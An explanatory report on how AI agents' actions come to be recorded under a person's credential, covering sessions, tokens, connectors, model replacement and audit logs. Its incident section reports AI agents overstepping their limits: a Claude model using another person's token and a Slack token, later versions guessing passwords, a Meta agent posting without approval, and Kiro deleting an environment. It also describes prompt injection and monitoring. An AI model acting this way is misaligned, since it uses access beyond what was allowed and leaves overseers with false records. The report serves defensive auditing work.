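# AI decisions recorded under a human's credential: how it happens, how audit logs detect it, and how to prevent it

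## What does a log entry under a person's name prove?

An audit log records what happens in a computer system, when, and through whose account. An entry in the log of an invented benefits office might read "user dreyes approved case 4471 at 12:14:07". The account a request came through doesn't establish which process (running program) sent it or who made the decision, but most readers will take the entry to mean that a caseworker named Reyes looked at the case shortly after noon and decided to approve it.

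The log entry proves only that some program presented a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of who is calling, and that the system matched it to the account dreyes. The request may have come from Reyes's browser, a script, or an AI agent, which is an AI model together with the software that lets it call tools and take actions. The entry also doesn't show who made the decision. It would be the same whether Reyes weighed the case and let an agent file the approval, or an agent weighed the case and Reyes only clicked to approve it.

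An AI agent that has a person's working credential can make decisions that are recorded as that person's, without the person's knowledge and without forging anything. Ordinary logs often cannot reveal this afterwards, because they hold the account name and little else that would distinguish the agent from the person. Detection depends on comparing records that different parties wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) applies that rule to the claim that an agent's log is complete: an auditor has to test the log against a record that the agent does not write, and events that no second record covers stay untested.

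### From sign-in to the "user" field

Reyes's working day starts with authentication. The *Glossary* for the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, defines this as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device, that belongs with an account. Reyes proves only control of the authenticator. The system infers from this that Reyes is the person signing in, and at that moment the inference is usually good.

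Authorization, the decision to grant access, is a separate step. NIST notes that software typically makes this decision automatically from the subject's attributes. In the benefits office, the system would check that dreyes has a role that allows approvals, but not whether anyone has thought about case 4471.

After a person authenticates, the system starts a session so that they don't have to type a password before every click. Under NIST's *Session Management*, the service generates a random secret of at least 64 bits and shares it with the software the person is running. The session then continues for whichever software can present the secret or prove that it holds it. In a browser, the secret is usually stored in a cookie, a short string that the browser attaches to each later request. By NIST's description, then, a session runs between two pieces of software, and the person is no longer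 part of the exchange.

Programs that call a service on someone's behalf more often carry an access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes the usual sequence. The program asks the account holder for permission. It takes proof of that permission to an authorization server, which issues a token, and then presents the token to the server that holds the data. That server checks that the token is valid and serves the request. The token is a string of characters that follows the word "Bearer" in the request's header.

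A bearer token, like a cloakroom ticket, works the same way for anyone who holds it. The holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key. In Jones and Hardt's sample response, the token lasts 3,600 seconds (one hour) and comes with a refresh token, which the program can exchange for a new access token when the first one expires.

Reyes does not have to be at the desk for any of this. NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the person is present, because the token and its refresh token can stay valid long after the session has ended and the person has left. A browser session closes after a period of inactivity, but any activity restarts that period, so a program that keeps sending requests through Reyes's open session would presumably keep it open until the overall time limit. Signing out may not end every session, because a session with the company's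 identity provider (the service that handles sign-in for many applications) and a session with any one application end independently.

When the approval of case 4471 arrives, the server looks up the cookie or token, finds the account it belongs to, and copies the account's identifier into the log. AWS's *Event attributes*, a guide to what log entries should contain, recommends identifying an authenticated user by such a value, which can be the user's database key, user name, or licence number. The "user" field is therefore a database value that the server looked up using a secret presented by software.

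Guidance for developers tends to blur the difference between an account and whoever acts through it. OWASP's *CRV2 LoggingCode*, an archived page from a non-profit that publishes software security advice, recommends recording the "User ID performing the action". The UK Department for Education's *Logging application errors and information* calls for "the user performing the action" but accepts an IP address or a user ID. This wording is harmless while people operate their own accounts, but it becomes misleading once software operates them too.

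*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, says that systems today often log an agent's call on a user's behalf in a way that makes it indistinguishable from the user's own action. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) says this is true of every downstream log when the agent uses a person's credential. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds controls for agents, and they argue from design without measuring logs in the field. "Every" looks too strong, because OWASP also recommends recording the caller's network address and the client program's self-reported name, and either could differ between Reyes's browser and an agent on a remote server. For the "user" field alone, though, their claim follows from how the field gets its value.

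### Audit records and non-repudiation

Security standards require more than a name and a time. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the relevant part of NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal cloud services. It requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or entities associated with it. The invented line lacks the place and the source. But a record could include every item and still not show who or what made the decision, because "associated with" covers the person who owns the account, the program that sent the request and the model that chose the action, and the control doesn't require separate fields for them.

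When people say that a log "proves" something, they usually have in mind the stronger property of non-repudiation. In the FedRAMP text, this means irrefutable evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action, and the listed actions include approvals. Evidence that either Reyes or a process acting for Reyes approved the case would therefore satisfy the control, even though the dispute is about which of the two did. FedRAMP includes non-repudiation only in its Class D baseline, while it includes the basic content of audit records in Classes B, C and D.

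Definitions elsewhere split in a similar way. NIST's *non-repudiation* entry collects about ten from different standards. Several concern digital signatures, which let a third party verify that data came from whoever possesses a particular private key. Others concern conduct and describe protection against an individual who falsely denies having done something, such as approving information. A signature can link an approval to a key, but linking it to Reyes requires the further assumption that nobody and nothing else could use that key. This assumption is false if an agent has access to the key. The definitions about conduct are much less useful to someone who truthfully denies an approval, because they address false denials.

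Standards writers know about this weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence identifies non-repudiation and the integrity of audit trails as gaps, and calls for logs that agents cannot easily tamper with. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a fuller record, with separate entries for the agent, the human whose mandate it acted under, the action, the target and the outcome. This record would require credentials that name both the agent and the person. It would identify the agent behind the approval of case 4471, but whether Reyes or the agent had judged the case would still depend on what the mandate covered.

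### Agents, harnesses, forks and adapters

A model on its own only produces output. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes an agent as the model plus everything around it that lets it act, and the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. If a model chooses to approve case 4471, it outputs a tool call, and the harness sends the request with whatever credential the software has available.

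That choice distinguishes agents from older automation. South points out that a button click in conventional software is a clear and auditable sign of intent, whereas an agent may start from a forwarded email thread and one line of instruction, and has to work out what the person wants and how far its authority goes. If Reyes tells an agent to "clear the simple ones", the agent, not Reyes, decides that case 4471 is simple.

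According to Cloudflare, which offers a platform for running agents, a harness usually handles approval flows, so the button that Reyes clicks may belong to the agent's own software. The harness also tends to keep a history. According to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, the company's software kit for building agents automatically writes the prompt, every tool call, every result and every response to disk. (Anthropic calls this history a "session", but it is not the sign-in session described above.) The benefits office could therefore have two records of what happened at 12:14:07, its own audit log and the harness's history.

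"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an agent's action before it takes effect, or can step in to stop it. The term applies whether the person reviews the action carefully or approves it by reflex, and whether the evidence of approval is a click that the agent's interface recorded or a permission that a separate server issued.

The word "fork" also has two meanings. It can mean a copy of a running agent. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*, written for a coding agent, describes a background copy that starts whenever the main agent calls for a helper without specifying a type. The copy inherits the conversation so far, the standing instructions and the tool definitions. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the built-in helpers inherit the parent conversation's permissions, with some extra restrictions on tools. A person who started one agent may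 therefore have several running with much the same access. "Fork" can also mean a copy of a model, made when someone duplicates the weights (the numbers that training produced) and runs or develops the copy separately, perhaps under the old name.

An adapter, likewise, can be a connector, software that links an agent to another system and often stores a credential for it. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. South notes that the standard does not yet fully settle how a connector should identify itself to a service such as Salesforce or GitHub, and that developers often write their own arrangements. The name in the log may therefore come from a credential stored by the connector. A fine-tuned adapter, by contrast, is a small set of added weights that changes how a model behaves, though the product name may stay the same. A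 forked agent or a connector makes it harder to tell which process sent the approval, while a forked model or a fine-tuned adapter makes it harder to tell what made the decision, since two systems with the same product name could judge case 4471 differently.

### What the person may not know

"Without the person's knowledge" can describe three situations. In the most extreme, Reyes does not know that the agent exists. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that this is normal inside companies, because anyone who can call a model's programming interface can create an agent. They conclude that an organisation has to measure how many agents it has, since no list of approved agents will include them all. For example, a colleague's experiment that still holds Reyes's token could act under Reyes's name.

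Probably more often, Reyes knows the agent well but does not know about this action. South describes agents that carry out tasks hours or days after the original instruction, when real-time approval is impractical. Long-lived tokens make such work possible, and background forks increase the amount of it. Reyes may have authorised the agent in March to sort incoming cases and never learned that it had begun to approve them.

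In the remaining situation, Reyes did click "approve", but without seeing what the decision was. South expects people to face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread, and warns that they may approve them reflexively. This situation is the hardest of the three to classify because the log entry is correct that a person acted on purpose at 12:14:07, but the substance of the decision came from somewhere else.

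Clicks of this kind happened before AI agents existed. NIST describes a cross-site request forgery in which a customer who is signed in to a bank clicks a malicious link in an email and unintentionally authorises a large transfer. The bank receives the request within a valid session, so a log that takes its "user" field from the session will name the customer. As a defence, NIST requires the submitted form to contain an identifier that the service must verify and that an outside page should not have. This would probably not stop an agent that drives Reyes's own browser, because the agent loads the real form, which already contains the identifier.

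The log line is identical in all three situations, but an investigator needs different evidence for each. If Reyes has never heard of the agent, the investigator needs to know which programs hold credentials for the account. If Reyes knows about the agent but not the action, the harness's history may contain the tool call that led to the approval. If Reyes clicked blindly, neither the list of programs nor the harness's history will settle much, and the investigator has to find out what was on the screen.

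## How can an AI's action come to be recorded under a person's name?

When Reyes approves a case in a browser, Reyes chooses the action, requests it and holds the credential for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that with an agent, the party that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. The service's log takes the name from the credential, so if an agent acts with a credential that names only Reyes, the log records the action under Reyes's name.

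An agent can inherit a credential in Reyes's name from a session Reyes started, use one Reyes stored in a connector, exchange its own credential for one, or keep using one Reyes granted for a task that ended long ago. A record can also be misleading when the agent has exactly the credential Reyes meant to give it, because a different model may now be making the decisions under the same agent name.

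### Inheriting a person's session

When one program starts another, the new program normally receives the same user ID and a copy of the environment, a set of named values that often includes keys and tokens. Coding agents get much of their access this way. *Agent Authenticator* lists what they typically pick up on a developer's machine: an SSH key (for signing in to remote servers), a GitHub access token, a profile for a cloud provider, and a token for publishing software packages. These credentials are on the machine because the developer uses them, and nobody issued them to the agent.

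Git, the tool most programmers use to track changes to code, records an author and a committer for every change and fills in both from the name and email address in the local settings. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) describes 338 lines of code that Claude Code wrote but GitHub credited to kody-w, because the agent had used kody-w's settings. The description of the change disclosed that Claude Code had generated it. According to *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025), Claude Code also adds a co-author line to each change by default. Readers can therefore discover the agent's involvement only if they look beyond the author field.

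Linux is a better example because its audit system has a field meant to identify the person behind a process. Every Linux process has a user ID, which determines what the process may do and changes when a person switches accounts. It also has an audit login ID, which is supposed to stay the same. A component called pam_loginuid sets the audit login ID when someone signs in. According to its manual page, Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)*, only entry-point programs, such as the remote sign-in service and the job scheduler, should use the component. The account-switching commands sudo and su should not, because they would overwrite the original identity.

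Every process that the person then starts inherits the login ID. *Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016) demonstrates this with an account numbered 1000. When the user switches to the administrator account, the user ID becomes 0 but the login ID stays 1000, and a new command-line shell opened from there has the same login ID. The audit system writes this number in the "auid" field of each record. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a process needs a special audit privilege to change the login ID once it is set, and an optional setting prevents changes altogether.

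If Reyes signs in to a server and starts an agent from the command line, every command the agent runs inherits Reyes's login ID. The audit records show that ID even if the agent switches accounts. Any fork that the agent starts as a child process inherits the ID as well. The kernel also numbers each login session, but processes inherit that number too, so it can distinguish Reyes's morning login from the afternoon one but not Reyes's commands from the agent's within a single login. The record of which process started which might distinguish those commands.

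This kind of inheritance produced misleading audit logs well before AI agents. In 2017, an administrator wrote to the Linux audit mailing list about an application started from the administrator's own login. The application launched background processes, and a second user then opened files through it. The audit log recorded the administrator's name every time. Steve Grubb (2017), in *auid of a script started by a daemon process*, agreed that this sounded like a problem and explained that the background processes had inherited the login ID of the session they started in. He suggested having systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines, start them instead. They would then belong to no one's session, and their login ID would be −1, which means unset.

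This remedy removes the wrong name from the log but doesn't add the right one. When the administrator asked whether the second user would now be missing from the log, Grubb replied that when users sign in as themselves, whatever they start carries their own ID. This doesn't help when a shared background process opens files for them. The same flaw would appear if Reyes started an agent from a terminal and colleagues then sent it tasks. Reyes would know that the agent was running, but the log would record every colleague's request under Reyes's name.

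Reyes does not have to be signed in. The job scheduler is one of the entry points that set the login ID, so an agent that runs as one of Reyes's nightly jobs would presumably appear in the log under Reyes's ID.

### Connectors that run on their maker's credential

A connector needs a credential for the system it reaches, and the easiest one to supply usually belongs to the person building it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building workplace agents, explicitly allows this. When the builder, whom Microsoft calls the "maker", adds a tool that requires signing in to another service, they can sign in with their own account. According to Microsoft, the agent then uses the maker's credentials with that service, no matter who is using the agent.

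Pentyala (2025) gives an example in which a user tells the agent "I want to register" and fills in a form in the chat. The agent signs in to Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, through the connection of the agent's maker and creates the record. Dataverse would presumably list the maker as the record's creator, since the connection supplied no other user. When publishing the agent, the maker sees a warning that anyone they share it with "can use the original author's credentials". But this comes before any colleague has used the agent, so the maker can't yet know what colleagues will ask it to do.

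Microsoft recommends the maker's credentials for low-risk uses, such as looking up a support team's phone number, and the user's own credentials for restricted data or work on the user's behalf. Case approvals belong in the second group. Copilot Studio allows both options by default, but an agent that runs unattended is largely limited to the maker's credentials. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes agents that start when someone creates a file or when a set time has passed. These triggers can use only the maker's credentials, and for the agent to run without a user, every action that requires signing in must use them too. According to a notice in D365 Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*, triggers that use each user's own credentials were due from June 2025, but Microsoft's overview still lists only the maker's.

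Administrators can forbid maker credentials. According to a notice that itelio republished, Microsoft scheduled the general release of this control for August 25, 2026, and leaves it off by default. Microsoft warns that turning it on will make scheduled and background agents fail, because each tool call will need a live user to sign in. A benefits office that wants an agent to sort cases overnight would therefore have to leave maker credentials on. It could perhaps create a separate account to serve as the maker, but an office that follows the normal steps will use an employee's account.

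Agents can also call Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automated workflows, which works in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *Share a cloud flow*, all users of a workflow use the connections embedded in it. An owner who gives colleagues permission only to run the workflow can choose whether each connector uses the colleague's connection or the owner's. The default is the colleague's, according to Microsoft's *Share by using the run-only option*. One setting in a sharing panel can therefore determine whose name appears in the receiving system's log. Workflows that operate a desktop computer use the permissions of the person who created the connection, although users can now select a different identity.

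OpenAI offers a similar choice for the shared agents that teams build in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* distinguishes connections that each user signs in to from "agent-owned" connections that everyone shares, and recommends a service account (one that belongs to software, not a person) for the shared kind. But administrators can let builders publish agents that use the builder's own credentials, and OpenAI warns that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to act "as the creator".

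In Slack, agents can use only shared connections because Slack cannot pause a run for each person to sign in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). OpenAI keeps its own logs of runs and connector calls, which could help link an action to a particular run, but the connected service would have only the builder's account as a record of who acted.

By default, these agents ask for approval before they change anything in a connected app. In a chat, that request seems likely to go to the person running the agent. If it does, the agent would act through the builder's account, and the connected app's log would record the action under the builder's name even though a colleague had knowingly approved it.

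Connectors outside these products often use credentials that someone has pasted in. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connector servers for the Model Context Protocol, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. A personal access token normally identifies the person who created it, regardless of who makes the request.

Anthropic chose a different design for Claude Tag, which places its model Claude in shared Slack channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues that when several people steer one agent, no single person's permissions would always be the right ones. In a channel, Claude therefore uses its own service accounts, which an administrator sets up. In direct messages, Claude uses the individual user's credentials, and Anthropic attributes the results to that user, except for pull requests (proposed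 code changes). The same request could thus be logged under a service account or under Reyes's name, depending on whether Reyes typed it in a channel or a direct message.

### Exchanging credentials for one that names only the user

If an organisation requires every user to sign in with their own account, a colleague's request no longer appears under the name of the agent's maker. Microsoft presents this as safer, since the agent can then do only what that user could do. But the action still runs under the user's identity, so the log identifies the person who made the request and may still have no field for the agent.

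A credential exchange can also cause an agent's action to be recorded under a person's name, even when the agent's service has its own identity. Suppose the benefits office installs a casework assistant on its own server, and Reyes signs in to it. When the assistant needs to reach the case system, its server proves its own identity to an authorization server, presents evidence that Reyes has signed in, and requests a token that the case system will accept. The assistant then sends the approval with this token.

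According to *Agent Authenticator*, the OAuth standard for exchanging tokens allows a token to name both the person on whose behalf a request is made and the party making it. A token that names both Reyes and the assistant supports delegation. If it names only Reyes, the assistant is impersonating Reyes in the technical sense, even though Reyes signed in willingly and the authorization server issued the token properly. The case system then accepts the token as valid and logs the action under the username dreyes.

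The authorization server had the identities of both Reyes and the assistant, but the case system received only Reyes's. If the token never carried the assistant's identity, an administrator cannot recover it from the case system's log, although the authorization server may have kept a record of the exchange. Reyes knows about signing in to the assistant, but may not know that it then makes decisions in a second system.

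A version of this can happen on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, through roles, which are sets of permissions that a caller can take on temporarily. An agent can start with its own role and then take on one intended for people, which is called role chaining. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* lists this as a practice to avoid, both because it gives the agent access meant only for people and because AWS wants agent and human activity to be distinguishable in audit logs. For an agent that serves application users, AWS instead recommends a token that carries both the agent's identity and the user's.

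Some systems skip the exchange and pass the user's name along. Oswal and Cadeddu describe an agent framework that puts the caller's identity in a request header, and a policy checker that accepts it without verification. The agent then effectively chooses whose authority it acts under. This is weaker than an exchange because no authorization server has confirmed that Reyes signed in. If the case system copies the header into its log, the entry for dreyes is based only on a value that the agent's own software supplied.

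### Permissions that outlast the task

Claude Code can run saved tasks called "routines" on Anthropic's servers, on a schedule or in response to an event. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* explains that a routine runs without approval prompts and keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. Anything it does through the user's linked accounts appears under that user's name. Code changes carry the user's GitHub name, and Slack messages and tickets in Linear, a project tracker, come from the user's accounts.

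A new routine includes all of the user's connectors by default, and the user has to remove any the routine doesn't need. Someone who sets up a routine to summarise code changes every night may also have let it write in Slack. One of Anthropic's sample instructions tells Claude to propose a code change "in 2 weeks". By then the user may have forgotten the request, but GitHub will still show the change as theirs.

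Someone other than the owner may also trigger a routine. It can run whenever a colleague opens a pull request, or when another program calls a web address with the routine's own bearer token. The owner can open each run afterwards and see what Claude did. Unless the owner lifts the restriction, the routine pushes code only to branches whose names begin with "claude/", which gives readers of the code history a clue. A Slack message sent through the user's account would have no branch name to indicate that an agent sent it.

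A stored token has a similar effect. AWS's identity service for agents can keep tokens for other companies' services in a vault, separated by agent and by user. According to AWS, the agent can retrieve a user's token without asking the user to sign in again while the token is valid. The separation prevents the agent from fetching a different user's token by mistake, but it does not establish that the user still wants the task done.

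The receiving system generally cannot distinguish an old permission from a recent one. If Reyes authorised an agent in March and it approves case 4471 in August, the case system records a valid request in August but not when Reyes last considered the agent. *Agent Authenticator* identifies this as a recurring failure in the incidents it reviews, where credentials authorised far more than the task required and lasted far longer than necessary.

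A person's permissions can remain in use after they leave their job. Microsoft says a shared Power Automate workflow continues to run after its creator leaves if it has another active owner. Steps that use the former employee's connections "might fail", and Microsoft recommends replacing those connections. A failure would alert someone to the problem, but if the connection still works, the receiving system may keep recording the workflow's actions under the former employee's name.

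### Replacing the model behind the same name

A log can be misleading even if it names the agent and the person separately. Suppose the case system had recorded "case-assistant, acting for dreyes". Reyes tested that assistant in March, found that it referred doubtful cases to a person, and allowed it to approve the simple ones. If the assistant's operator replaced its model between March and August, the August entry would show the same two names, even though Reyes never tested the model that made the decision.

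Such replacements are a normal part of running models. vLLM, a program for serving models, lets an operator load new weights for a fine-tuned adapter while keeping the adapter's name. Its documentation recommends this for systems that learn continuously. The *PEFT documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used fine-tuning library shows how to replace the weights of an adapter called "default" while the model stays loaded, and the new adapter keeps that name. Serving a forked model at the address the agent already uses would have the same effect.

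Customers who rent a model may not be the ones who replace it. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, offers several update policies for OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, one moves a customer to each new default version, another upgrades only when the current version retires, and a third never upgrades automatically, so the model stops working when it retires. A customer can delay a replacement but cannot keep the model that Reyes tested running on Azure indefinitely. Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default. That notice probably reaches whoever manages the Azure account, not a caseworker whose name appears on the decisions.

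Recording the model version would help, but the recorded value may not come from the model's provider. LangChain, which supplies software for connecting models to applications, notes that Azure does not return the version with each response by default. Developers who want to record it have to enter it themselves, and LangChain does not check the value. If Azure then upgrades the model and nobody edits the setting, the application's log will keep showing the old version.

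An agent's instructions can change as well as its model. In ChatGPT's shared agents, OpenAI lets invited colleagues edit an agent's instructions and publish new versions, while some of the agent's connections remain tied to its owner. A colleague could tell the agent to treat more cases as simple, and it might continue to act through Reyes's account. OpenAI keeps a version history and a log of changes to each agent, so an investigator could compare the instructions from March and August, but nothing in the case system's log would give them a reason to.

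Oswal and Cadeddu point out that controls can identify an agent, authorise it and record its actions accurately even if an attacker replaced one of its components the day before. A routine upgrade leaves the same gap. The new model may well be better than the old one, but the unchanged name looks like evidence that the person's original judgement still applies.

### Ordinary settings, without an attacker

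In each of these routes, someone builds an agent, lends it access that already works, and accepts a default. Nobody has to steal a password or alter a log. Giving the agent its own account takes more effort, because an administrator has to create the account and decide what it may do. The person who takes the shortcut gets a working agent immediately, but makes the log harder to interpret for whoever has to read it months later. Attackers can exploit the same arrangements, and agents have sometimes used credentials that nobody gave them, but the name in the log can be misleading even when neither happens.

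The list of bad practices in AWS's guidance starts with reusing human credentials for agents. AWS warns that this makes it impossible to distinguish agents' actions from people's in audit logs, and it rates the risk of not separating the two as "High". The guidance is good evidence that a large provider recognises the problem, and it supports the claim that the problem is real. However, AWS sells the identity services it recommends as a remedy, and it gives no figures for how many customers make these mistakes, so the guidance cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

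The same list warns against solving this problem by having several agents share one service account. Their actions would no longer appear under a person's name, but an investigator still could not tell which agent acted. AWS also distinguishes between giving an agent its own identity and giving it its own permissions, which people often confuse. Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but its actions will still appear as Reyes's if it uses Reyes's credential.

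The routes can also combine. Reyes might build a case assistant in March using a personal connection and set it to run every night. A colleague could rewrite its instructions in May, the provider could change the model in June, and Reyes could move to another department in July. If the assistant then approves case 4471 in August, the approval is logged under Reyes's name, even though nobody has broken in and every component has worked as documented. The table shows what each route looks like from the person's side and from the receiving system's.

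| Route | What the person knows | What the receiving system sees | What its log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited session | Usually that the agent is running, but not every command or every colleague's request | A process from the person's session, or a request with the person's keys or tokens | The person's login ID or account |
| Maker's connector | That they built and shared the agent, but not what each colleague asks it to do | A valid connection that belongs to the maker | The maker, even when a colleague made the request |
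| Exchange for a user-only credential | That they signed in to one service, but perhaps not that an agent then acts in another | A valid token that names only the user | The user, with no mention of the agent |
| Permission that outlasts the task | That they once agreed, but perhaps not that the agent is still acting | A credential that still works | The person, possibly after they have forgotten the task or left the job |
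| Replaced model | That they authorised an agent with this name, but often not that its model has changed | The same agent name and credential as before | The same names as before, with no sign of the replacement |

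## Has it happened, and how common is it?

AI agents have acted through people's credentials without their approval, and Anthropic has reported that its own model did this. How often it happens is unknown. Few cases are public, and the published accounts tend to omit the most important detail for this report, which is whose name the receiving system recorded.

### Another user's token

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's staff, who used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for their own work while it was still in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, its report on testing the model, describes a user asking the model to open a pull request on GitHub when it wasn't signed in. Instead of asking the user to sign in, the model used a personal access token that it knew belonged to somebody else.

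If the pull request went through, GitHub would normally have listed the token's owner as the person who opened it. The commits might have carried a different name, taken from the local Git settings, so the record could have contained two people's names but not the agent's.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the token's owner found out or whether anyone corrected the record. The owner presumably had no part in the task and didn't know an agent was acting in their name.

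On another occasion, the model needed to look something up in an internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It used a Slack token on the computer where it was running to ask a Slack bot, and the question appeared in a public channel from its user's account. Unless the message mentioned an agent, colleagues would have had little reason to doubt that the user had typed it. Staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, so this is a case of inherited access. The user presumably knew about the agent but may not have known about the message until it was posted.

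Both cases seem to have caused little harm. A Slack message asking a bot a question is unlikely to hurt anyone, though the same token would presumably have let the model message people too.

Anthropic learned about such behaviour from its staff and from an automated monitor. It asked staff to report anything concerning or surprising, which together with informal feedback produced hundreds of observations. The monitor, built on an older Claude model, checked roughly 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code. The two cases above appear to come from the staff reports. The monitor then found occasional further incidents of the same kind, which Anthropic describes as "aggressively acquiring authentication tokens" without giving a count. Both methods relied on people who had worked with the agent or on records of what it did, and someone who started from GitHub's list of pull requests would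 have had much less evidence.

The findings on internal use of two later models do not include this behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, lists no use of another person's token, even though the company was by then monitoring most of its internal traffic. It reports, however, that early versions very rarely attempted to widen their own access, in one instance by trying to guess an administrator password. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes an early version that was accidentally logged out of a service during a test, tried common passwords, and eventually got in another way. Anthropic's review of that model's training also found some instances where it worked around a restriction to reach tools, credentials or information it was not meant to have.

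I would not read much into the missing tokens, because these lists give notable examples and are not complete inventories.

Anthropic also notes that Opus 4.8 had less internal use before release than the model it was compared with, which left fewer chances to observe rare behaviour.

### Unapproved actions at Meta and Amazon

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which draws on internal messages and an incident report. Another employee acted on the answer, which Futurism reports contained inaccurate information. For nearly two hours, unauthorised employees could access systems holding sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's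 *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information and said that no user data was mishandled.

There is good evidence that the agent posted without approval, but not that the forum falsely recorded the post as a human's. Futurism reports that, according to Meta, a footer marked the reply as coming from a bot. It is unconfirmed whose account the agent used. If it was the engineer's, the forum's database could attribute the post to the engineer despite the footer.

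The employee who followed the agent's advice made the change that exposed the data. A log naming this employee would correctly identify who acted, even though much of the judgement behind the change came from the agent. Giving the agent better credentials would not have changed that log entry.

The Amazon case is more contested. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers use. The Standard relays a Financial Times report that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon says it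 is entirely false that a second event affected its cloud business.

A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever operated them and gave them the same permissions. By both accounts, Kiro worked with access meant for a person. The engineer evidently knew that Kiro was running, but may not have known that it was about to delete anything. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but not whether it asked on this occasion.

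The two explanations are compatible, because "user error" explains why the deletion was possible but not who decided on it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. This is right about permissions, since a role that allows deletion allows it for everyone who uses the role. But an ordinary tool deletes an environment when someone tells it to, and according to the Financial Times, Kiro chose to delete this one.

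Amazon has not made public what its logs recorded, so this case can't confirm a misattribution either. The incident came to light because a service stopped working. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which could have a second person check an agent's change before it is made. However, The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

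### Outsiders acting as a user

In the cases so far, the agent was working for someone inside the organisation. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform, which companies use to automate internal requests. The flaw could have let an outsider impersonate a user without signing in and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The victim did not have to click on anything. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

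The Hacker News (2026) reports that Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found the flaw and reported it in October 2025. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on October 30 and disclosed the problem the following January. There is no evidence that anyone exploited it in a real attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also lists exploitation as "none" in an assessment that MITRE includes in the entry.

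This is therefore a documented weakness with no known victim. The lack of evidence is a little less reassuring than it would be for other flaws, because an attacker who acts as a valid user may leave log entries that look like that user's ordinary work, rather than obvious damage such as deleted files.

An outsider can also use the agent without attacking the sign-in system. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. If an applicant's letter contained a hidden instruction to approve case 4471, and Reyes's agent followed it, the log would record the approval under Reyes's name even though the applicant had effectively made the decision. According to The Hacker News, AppOmni showed two months before the ServiceNow disclosure that attackers could use hidden instructions to make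 ServiceNow's agents, under their default settings, take actions such as changing records.

Developers measure how often such attacks work. Anthropic tested its models as browser agents in 129 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With the company's strongest safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5. But Anthropic chose the environments so that the model would always see the attack. Estimating a success rate for real users would also require knowing how often attacks reach the model in ordinary use.

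### What surveys can measure

Surveys might help make up for the shortage of cases. In 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, which sells identity-management software, reported that 28% of organisations can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all of their environments. A human sponsor is the person answerable for an agent, and an environment is a separate place where an organisation runs software, such as a cloud account or its own servers.

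The other 72% of organisations don't necessarily have false records. That group would include an organisation that could trace agents' actions in only nine environments out of ten. Also, an action that can't be traced because agents share a service account isn't recorded under the wrong person's name.

The 28% could also be too high. Suppose the benefits office runs all of its agents on caseworkers' credentials. Every log entry then names a caseworker, so a manager could sincerely answer that the office can trace every action to a human, even though this arrangement is the most likely to put a decision under the wrong name.

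Strata sells products for this problem, so it gains if organisations conclude that their current systems fall short. The figure may still be accurate, but a sponsor can influence which questions a survey includes and which answers appear in the headline. The same caution applies to 1Password's survey of 1,000 staff, because the company sells software for managing passwords and other credentials.

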